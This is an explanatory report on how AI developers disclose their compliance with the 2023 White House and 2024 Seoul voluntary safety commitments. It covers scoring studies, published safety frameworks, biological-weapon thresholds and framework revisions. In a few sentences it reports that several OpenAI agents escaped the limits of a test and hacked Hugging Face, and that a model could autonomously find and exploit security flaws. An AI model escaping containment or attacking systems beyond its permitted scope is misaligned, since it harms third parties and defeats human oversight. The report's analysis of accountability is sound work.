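# How AI companies report on their own White House and Seoul safety commitments

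## What the companies promised and what they had to report

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made two sets of voluntary safety promises to governments. Seven of them made the first set to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023, and nine more signed later. The second dates from the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea in May 2024. Both sets deal mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Neither set is law, carries its own penalty or provides for a monitor, so most of what the public knows about compliance comes from the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, company leaders signed a further voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with President Donald Trump.

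### The eight White House commitments

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple signed last, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

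The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies agreed to:

1. Red-team their models, which means testing them by trying to make them behave harmfully, with outside experts as well as staff. The testers were to look at weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
2. Share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum that they would join or set up.
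3. Guard unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Build watermarks or similar tools so that people can tell when AI made a sound recording or an image.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them.
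7. Give priority to research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about the technology.

A scope clause limited what the July signatories had promised. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could therefore release a new model equal to GPT-4 without having to red-team it or report on it.

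The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold for September's new signatories, applying the model-specific commitments to any model more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". The change probably reflects who was signing. A company well behind OpenAI might never have built a model that the July clause covered, whereas the September clause covered each new model that beat the company's own best. A smaller or cheaper model released afterwards was still not covered.

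The word "current" is ambiguous in both versions. If it means current at signing, nearly every flagship model since 2023 is in scope. If it means current at release, a July signatory must report only when its new model surpasses every rival's, and a second-place model is exempt however capable it is. Wang, Huang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the most thorough outside study of the commitments, by judging each company on its flagship model, though they acknowledged that other models might be in scope too.

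The September text also has qualifiers that the July text lacks. The new signatories would red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and their testers would consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The mention of contracts allows a company to withhold information because of an agreement with a customer or supplier.

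### What the White House signatories had to publish

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish reports. They promised one for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). The company has to describe its evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The commitment sets no deadline or format, and it lets the company decide which releases are significant.

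The red-teaming commitment also includes a promise to disclose safety procedures in those same reports, which adds to what the reports must cover but doesn't require a second publication. The White House's introduction to the July text describes a general duty to test systems and make the results public, which is broader than the commitments themselves.

A report under the sixth commitment describes a model. It need not cover whether the company secured the model's weights, told a government about a dangerous capability or paid anyone a bounty. If the company publishes nothing on those matters, a reader can't tell whether it kept its word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may well satisfy a commitment without leaving any public evidence of it. Companies also have a decent reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since that would help a thief. Wang and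 colleagues still think that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business.

No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day of the first announcement, the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. ...* (2023) that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told reporters that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Two years later, Wang and colleagues called the lack of a monitor a design flaw and suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing to show what they had done about each commitment.

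Even a monitor would have had trouble judging compliance from the wording. The companies promised red-teaming without saying how much was enough, and they promised to work on "protecting children" without saying from what. Companies in very different businesses also made the same eight commitments, including some that, as Wang and colleagues point out, largely do not develop models and so have few weights to guard.

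The commitments have no end date. The companies said they intended to keep to them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text assigns no one to decide when that has happened. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place because they were the companies' own.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments. The UK government added more companies to the official page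 for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. They joined three days before the start of the Paris summit, the deadline for the main promise.

That main promise was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The central part of a framework is the risk threshold, the level of risk or capability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or else not develop or release the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from OpenAI. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological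 or chemical threat. OpenAI can deploy a model that reaches this threshold only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the danger. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as held in the document archive AGORA, is a short text in which the signatories first affirm a list of current best practices and then make commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. The list repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word, so companies that never dealt with the Biden White House, such as xAI, Mistral and Zhipu.ai, also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations.

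Under paragraphs I to VI, a company assesses the risks of a model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models come. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. It keeps investing in its ability to do all this and assigns staff and resources to the work.

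Paragraph IV holds the strongest promise in either set. Companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed this in the UK government's announcement and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Each company sets its own threshold, though governments and other "trusted actors" may advise on it. Companies also judge whether the remaining risk is low enough, since they may go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

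### What the Seoul signatories had to disclose

Paragraph VII covers public disclosure, and its wording reaches further than anything in the White House text. Companies will provide "public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)", which covers whether and how they carry out their promises as well as what a model can do. The same sentence lets a company withhold information where disclosure "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the ...". It is unclear whether the proportionality test limits both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it limits only the commercial one, any increase in risk, however slight, justifies withholding information. Either way, the text assigns the judgment to no one else, so the company makes it.

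Companies that withhold information from the public "should still share more detailed information" with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The "should" here is weaker than the "will" used earlier. A home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI or Anthropic is the United States. The British government announced the commitments and maintains the list of signatories, but the text does not entitle it to the information those companies withhold.

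Under Paragraph VIII, a company must explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its framework and "their adherence to that framework". Because of the words "if at all", a company that lets no outsiders check its adherence can meet the paragraph by saying so.

The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach as the science develops, if they announce the change and give "their reasons, through public updates". They apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is wider than the July 2023 clause because it includes models that only equal the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models are less advanced could still argue that it has no frontier model to assess, although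 the UK government announced that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks".

British members of parliament have asked who makes sure that the companies comply. In July 2025 the technology minister Feryal Clark replied to one such question that the government expected all the companies that had signed to "stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clark added that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was discussing the frameworks of all major developers with them. Asked in another question for an assessment of Google's compliance in the case of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, Clark repeated the expectation and mentioned the same discussions (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

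The institute does test some models before release, so the British government may know more than it publishes. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That September Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether the voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

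### Promise, report and check

When the companies signed in Seoul, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". How much the commitments can help depends on the kind of evidence each company makes available.

A company makes a promise if, for example, it publishes a framework committing it to test every new frontier model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that can. Readers can judge how strict the promise is, but it is not evidence that the tests took place. If the company later states, whether in a progress update or in answer to a journalist, that its testers ran them on a particular model and found the risk acceptable, it has made a self-report. A self-report is some evidence, and experts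 can criticize a detailed one, but the company chose the tests and which results to include. Outside verification requires someone the company does not control to check the claim using more than the company has published, for instance by rerunning the tests or reading the internal records.

Both sets of commitments include external red-teaming, which comes close to outside verification but falls short of it. Experts invited to attack a model learn about that model, but they may learn nothing about how the company stores the model's weights or whether it followed its own framework. Neither set of commitments required anyone to check these things.

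A government may also be able to check a promise that the public cannot read. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which the US government may review frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, as Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

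## Progress reports and what scoring the public record found

The companies that signed the White House commitments have mostly described their compliance when asked. The British government asked before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, MIT Technology Review in 2024, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, in December 2024. Each asked its own questions and the companies chose how to answer, so the replies are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues later scored all sixteen companies' public statements on a common scale.

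### What the companies said

On 27 October 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies at the request of the UK Technology Secretary, according to CADE's *Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, among top AI firms sharing safety policies*. The UK government also lists a policy from Inflection, so all seven of the first White House signatories wrote one. The government expected the policies to show how companies were "putting into practice AI safety commitments". But it had asked about nine areas of safety, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The companies were therefore responding to a different list from the commitments they had signed in Washington.

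Meta's summit document shows how freely a company could interpret a commitment. It counted Meta's publications about its models' capabilities and limitations as information sharing. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they thought sharing information with other companies and governments had to mean more than publishing it.

Heikkila (2024) marked the first anniversary of the commitments by asking the seven companies what they had done about each one (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*). All but Inflection replied. Heikkila found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and public reporting. Wang and colleagues, who summarize the article, call the companies' responses brief.

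The Brennan Center asked for a written statement on each numbered commitment. Its request also covered a separate accord on AI and elections, which 27 companies had signed in Munich in February 2024. Google, Inflection and Palantir went through the eight White House commitments one by one. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, described the company's work in general terms without following the numbering, and Microsoft's reply dealt only with elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) then graded only the elections accord. Twelve of the 27 signatories had replied, and the center accepted their replies without verifying them.

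Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, while the replies were still arriving. Google, Inflection and Palantir had answered a few days earlier. Amazon answered on 28 January that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". This is some evidence that Amazon still recognized the commitments under the new administration, though it made no promise about the future.

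Companies have also reported without being asked. Wang and colleagues list eight signatories, out of sixteen, that had published something about their conduct under the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They cite Anthropic's web page as a good example because it matched each commitment to the company's actions. The page covered 72 promises, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*.

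Anthropic later removed several of the 2023 White House commitments from the page, including those on sharing information about AI risks and on research into bias. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, discovered the removal, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic links its sections on risk assessment, information sharing and public reporting to the Seoul commitments and to a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, but not to the White House commitments. The deletion makes the 2023 promises harder to follow up, but it does not show that Anthropic has abandoned the work, since those sections still describe much of it.

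### Which claims a reader could check

The table gives two claims from each of the six largest developers among the signatories. C2PA is an industry coalition that sets a standard for recording where an image or video came from, and content credentials are labels that follow that standard.

| Company | Claim a reader could check | Claim too vague to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It joined C2PA | It aims to minimize personal information in training | Wang and colleagues |
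| Anthropic | It publishes a risk report every three to six months | It has "a comprehensive cybersecurity program" | Anthropic |
| Google | It helped to create a $10 million fund for safety research | It red-teams its frontier models "on key areas" | Google's reply |
| Microsoft | Its subsidiary LinkedIn displays content credentials | Its election campaign reached "hundreds of millions of people" | Microsoft's reply |
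| Meta | It has published material on its models' capabilities and limitations | It assesses models for "autonomous cyber capabilities" | Wang and colleagues; a Meta spokesperson |
| Amazon | Its image generator adds C2PA metadata | It did "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" | Schrantz |

The checkable claims are about things a company has joined, paid for or released. Most of the vague ones are about testing and security, which matter more for severe risks. A reader could confirm every claim in the second column and still not know whether any of the six companies tests its models well.

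Some companies commit to less than they first seem to. Asked how it protects model weights, Google replied that it keeps its models on its own infrastructure, "where we can apply" its security framework. This wording leaves open whether Google does apply the framework, and to which models. Anthropic describes the risk-assessment methods it lists as techniques it "may employ".

Outside critics have tested a few of the claims. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, reported that the bug bounties run by Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves,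 a risk the commitments name. Meta's spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for this, but pointed to its assessments of cyber capabilities as a possible precursor. Meta's answer to this narrow question from a journalist was more informative than most of the written progress reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum and information sharing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House that they would share information about risks through such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

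Part of the Forum's work is public. According to Anthropic, the Forum aims to advance safety research, standards and evaluations. The $10 million fund in the table is a project of the Forum's founding members and philanthropic partners. In its reply, Google describes the fund as money for independent researchers to develop ways to evaluate and red-team frontier models.

Private exchanges between members are much harder to assess. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for sharing information on risks mostly because they belonged to the Forum. They justified OpenAI's score by saying that the Forum "shares information as desired", citing the Forum's own website. Members have good reason to keep some exchanges private, since a description of a new jailbreak would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell from membership alone whether a company has ever warned a competitor about anything.

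In its own account of information sharing, Google listed tools it had contributed to a public research program, its signature on the Seoul commitments, jointly written guidance, work on a safety benchmark and a competition to find flaws in image generators, but no private warnings about dangerous capabilities.

The commitment covers sharing information with governments as well as with other companies. Wang and colleagues found evidence of non-public sharing with government only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. All sixteen companies belonged to the institute's consortium, so each got a point for joining a forum. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the consortium exchanged confidential information about risks.

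In its July 2026 update, Anthropic said the Forum planned to share information with a broader range of non-member organizations. Ten of the sixteen White House signatories were not Forum members at the end of 2024.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the commitment on public reporting became seven indicators and the one on model weights became three. With sixteen companies, that made 480 judgments. A company got a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The team did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two members judged every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

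The point totals below follow from the percentages that the authors report for each company and commitment.

| Commitment | Points awarded | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| Model weight security | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 72 of 112 | 64% |
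| Research on harms to society | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Helping with society's problems | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| All commitments | 251 of 480 | 52% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The reported average varies between versions of the paper. The September 2025 revision gives 52.3% in its results, which matches the 251 points, but 53% in its abstract. The conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%, while the abstract on its journal page gives 52%.

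The revised paper has a larger discrepancy near the top of the ranking. Its text gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 83.3% each, but its table of scores by commitment works out to 80% for Anthropic and 73% for Microsoft. The table is probably right, because its scores reproduce the paper's reported average of 74.4% for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

Those six companies took the top six places, and the other ten averaged 39%. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, far too few to explain the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September (69% versus 42.5%). Since both groups had at least fifteen months to act, the authors suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

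The high score for watermarking is misleading. Companies whose main models don't produce sound or images got all four points by default, and only seven of the sixteen made models that do. If the other nine all got their points this way, companies received 36 of the 251 points without taking any action. Leaving those cases out would lower the overall average to about 48%. The other seven companies still averaged more than 80% on watermarking, so it remains the commitment with the best public record.

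A yes-or-no score also hides differences in quality, and the authors had to decide how generous to be. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the authors note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were much stricter about helping citizens understand AI, and no company got that point. OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for AI education with Microsoft, but the fund's description mentioned only AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations or impact. Microsoft hosted a series about AI with the comedian Trevor Noah, which the authors rejected as a one-time effort.

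At least one of the points is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with extending its bug bounty to flaws in its models, citing the company's 2023 announcement. Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that the program excluded such flaws. Changing that point would move OpenAI's score by only about three percentage points, but the disagreement shows that even claims about a public program can be hard to settle.

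### Model weight security and the meaning of a zero

The lowest average in the study, 17%, is for model weight security. The three indicators ask whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Three indicators for sixteen companies make 48 cells in the table, and the authors filled eight of them:

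- Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got the point for cybersecurity practices.
- Anthropic alone got the point for an insider-threat program.
- Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got the point for limiting access.

All eight points went to these five companies, and the other eleven scored zero. The paper's detailed entry for Palantir conflicts with this, giving the company all three points by default on the ground that it doesn't develop frontier models. The headline figure of 17% excludes those points. Including them would raise the total to 11 of 48, or 23%, and the overall average to 52.9%, and would leave ten companies on zero.

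A zero means that the authors found no public document good enough to earn the point, so it doesn't prove that the company did nothing. Inflection, for example, scored zero on weight security. On 16 January 2025, just over two weeks after the study's cutoff, Inflection said in a reply to the Brennan Center that it encrypts its weights and restricts them to authorized staff who have passed additional background checks. If that was already true in December, Inflection scored zero despite having these safeguards. Publishing the statement before the cutoff would have raised its score, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the statement, so it doesn't show that the weights were safe.

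For seven of the eight commitments, a low score may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of action. Under the eighth, public reporting, the companies had promised to publish, so the 40 points they missed there are better evidence of broken promises than the 40 they missed on model weights. They are still not conclusive, because the scoring covered each company's flagship model, and some of those models may have fallen outside the commitments' scope. Anthropic was the only company to get all seven points for public reporting. OpenAI missed two, one because its report on o1 did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.

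Wang and colleagues think companies could safely disclose more. On the security of model weights, their evidence is that at least one company had met each of the three indicators. This is persuasive for basic facts, such as whether an insider-threat program exists, but less so for the details an auditor would need to judge whether the program works.

### What the scores can be used for

The paper makes three recommendations for future commitments. Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Governments should tailor commitments to a company or its role in the industry, as the White House did in 2024 when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a set of commitments on sexual images. Companies should report regularly in a standard form so that the public can check what they did.

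The last recommendation would also help show whether the commitments changed anything, which can't be determined from the scores. For instance, all sixteen companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, but they have a commercial reason to advertise those anyway. Wang and colleagues want the reports to make clear what companies did that they would not have done without the commitments.

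The scores reflect 2024 and do not cover any model or document released since, so a company could have improved or slipped in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) is more recent, but it assesses eight developers on the Seoul commitments, not the White House ones. It also relies partly on self-reports. Where it rates a company's safety framework as "substantially implemented", it bases the rating on the company's own answer to a survey.

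## Published safety frameworks as evidence on the Seoul commitments

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to verify, because anyone can check whether a company has done it. It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework, because most of the testing and decision-making happens in private.

### Who has published a framework

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes frameworks from twelve signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As of December 2025, six others had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on the user's own device.

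METR (2025) already listed the same twelve companies in March 2025, so those that missed the February deadline were at most a few weeks late, except xAI. It had published only a draft by March and released the final version in August. No other signatory joined the list that year.

Little seems to have changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, records no published framework for Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and recommends that Mistral publish one. The count is still twelve of twenty unless one of the six has published a framework since then.

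Three of the six are Chinese: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China requires providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They note that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophic risk. Complying with these rules therefore doesn't replace the framework that the three companies promised in Seoul.

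### How a framework deals with biological weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each applied their frameworks to the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European law. Both use the same main biological threshold, which is meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. A higher threshold covers models that help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without a person.

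Anthropic's first threshold was similar. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and deploy such weapons. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and its test is whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. METR quotes all three definitions, none of which quantifies how much help is too much.

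The companies then test for the ability. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, which can rule out that a model has reached the threshold but can't prove that it has. To establish that, OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and makes what it calls "a holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate part of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public biology benchmark. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels as an early warning. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that one Google DeepMind model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

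OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its main biological threshold, and during development as well at the higher threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model weights. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release.

Company leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI makes a recommendation and management makes the final decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of executives.

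The public sees only part of this process. OpenAI publishes test results in a report on each model. It also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but does not promise in its framework to publish that reasoning in full. Anthropic promised to publish summaries without sensitive details. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk.

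Microsoft's framework rates each model low, medium, high or critical, and "medium" includes models that give an expert some help with a known weapon. Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could lead to them. A model reaches Meta's threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This threshold could become harder to reach as rival models improve, because help that is available elsewhere is no longer unique. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta also decides on safeguards case by case and lists only examples.

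### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Some published safety frameworks lack the risk thresholds or the conditions for halting that companies promised in Seoul. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. Cohere's had none. By this measure, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published the core of their commitments.

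SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, examined the same twelve frameworks in much more detail. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

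| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Score if a company adopted every best provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This counters the objection that the criteria are impossible to meet. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

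Stelling and colleagues found that the wording of the frameworks is a serious obstacle to accountability. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise to consider a pause, because it could consider pausing and decide against it.

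Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural because AI risk management is so young, and they call their criteria aspirational. The criteria also go beyond the Seoul commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

The scores also measure companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21% to 20% because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments in some areas, although other assessments put Google DeepMind well ahead.

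A company's conduct can differ greatly from its documents, as xAI's did. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limitations, despite having committed to share evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, released the following month, omitted those thresholds. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute nevertheless listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answer. It listed OpenAI's implementation as in progress and the extent of Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear.

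### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks

The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain why. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

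OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A secret or total retreat would clearly breach these conditions, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The conditions also don't resolve a concern that Stelling and colleagues raise about several frameworks, which is that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure risk against each other. A company could stay slightly safer than its least careful rival and still be much less safe than it first promised.

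The revision improved the document in other ways. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the new version "clearly better", with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it said OpenAI rarely specified how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under its earlier policy, it had set conditions for halting both development and deployment if its safeguards were inadequate. According to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful developers went ahead could make the world less safe. That could well be true if the companies that carried on had weaker safeguards.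 But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them pauses.

The Seoul promise to hold back a model that no safeguard can make acceptable has no exception for what competitors do. If either company went ahead with such a model to keep up with a rival, it would break the promise even if its own framework allowed the decision.

Frequent revisions also make the promises harder to follow. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety framework in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and has since reached version 3.4. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a further rewrite in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence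 that the company's Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is some evidence that OpenAI applies its thresholds even when the result is inconvenient, although OpenAI itself ran the assessment and decided what followed from it.

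### The July 2026 study of weakened commitments

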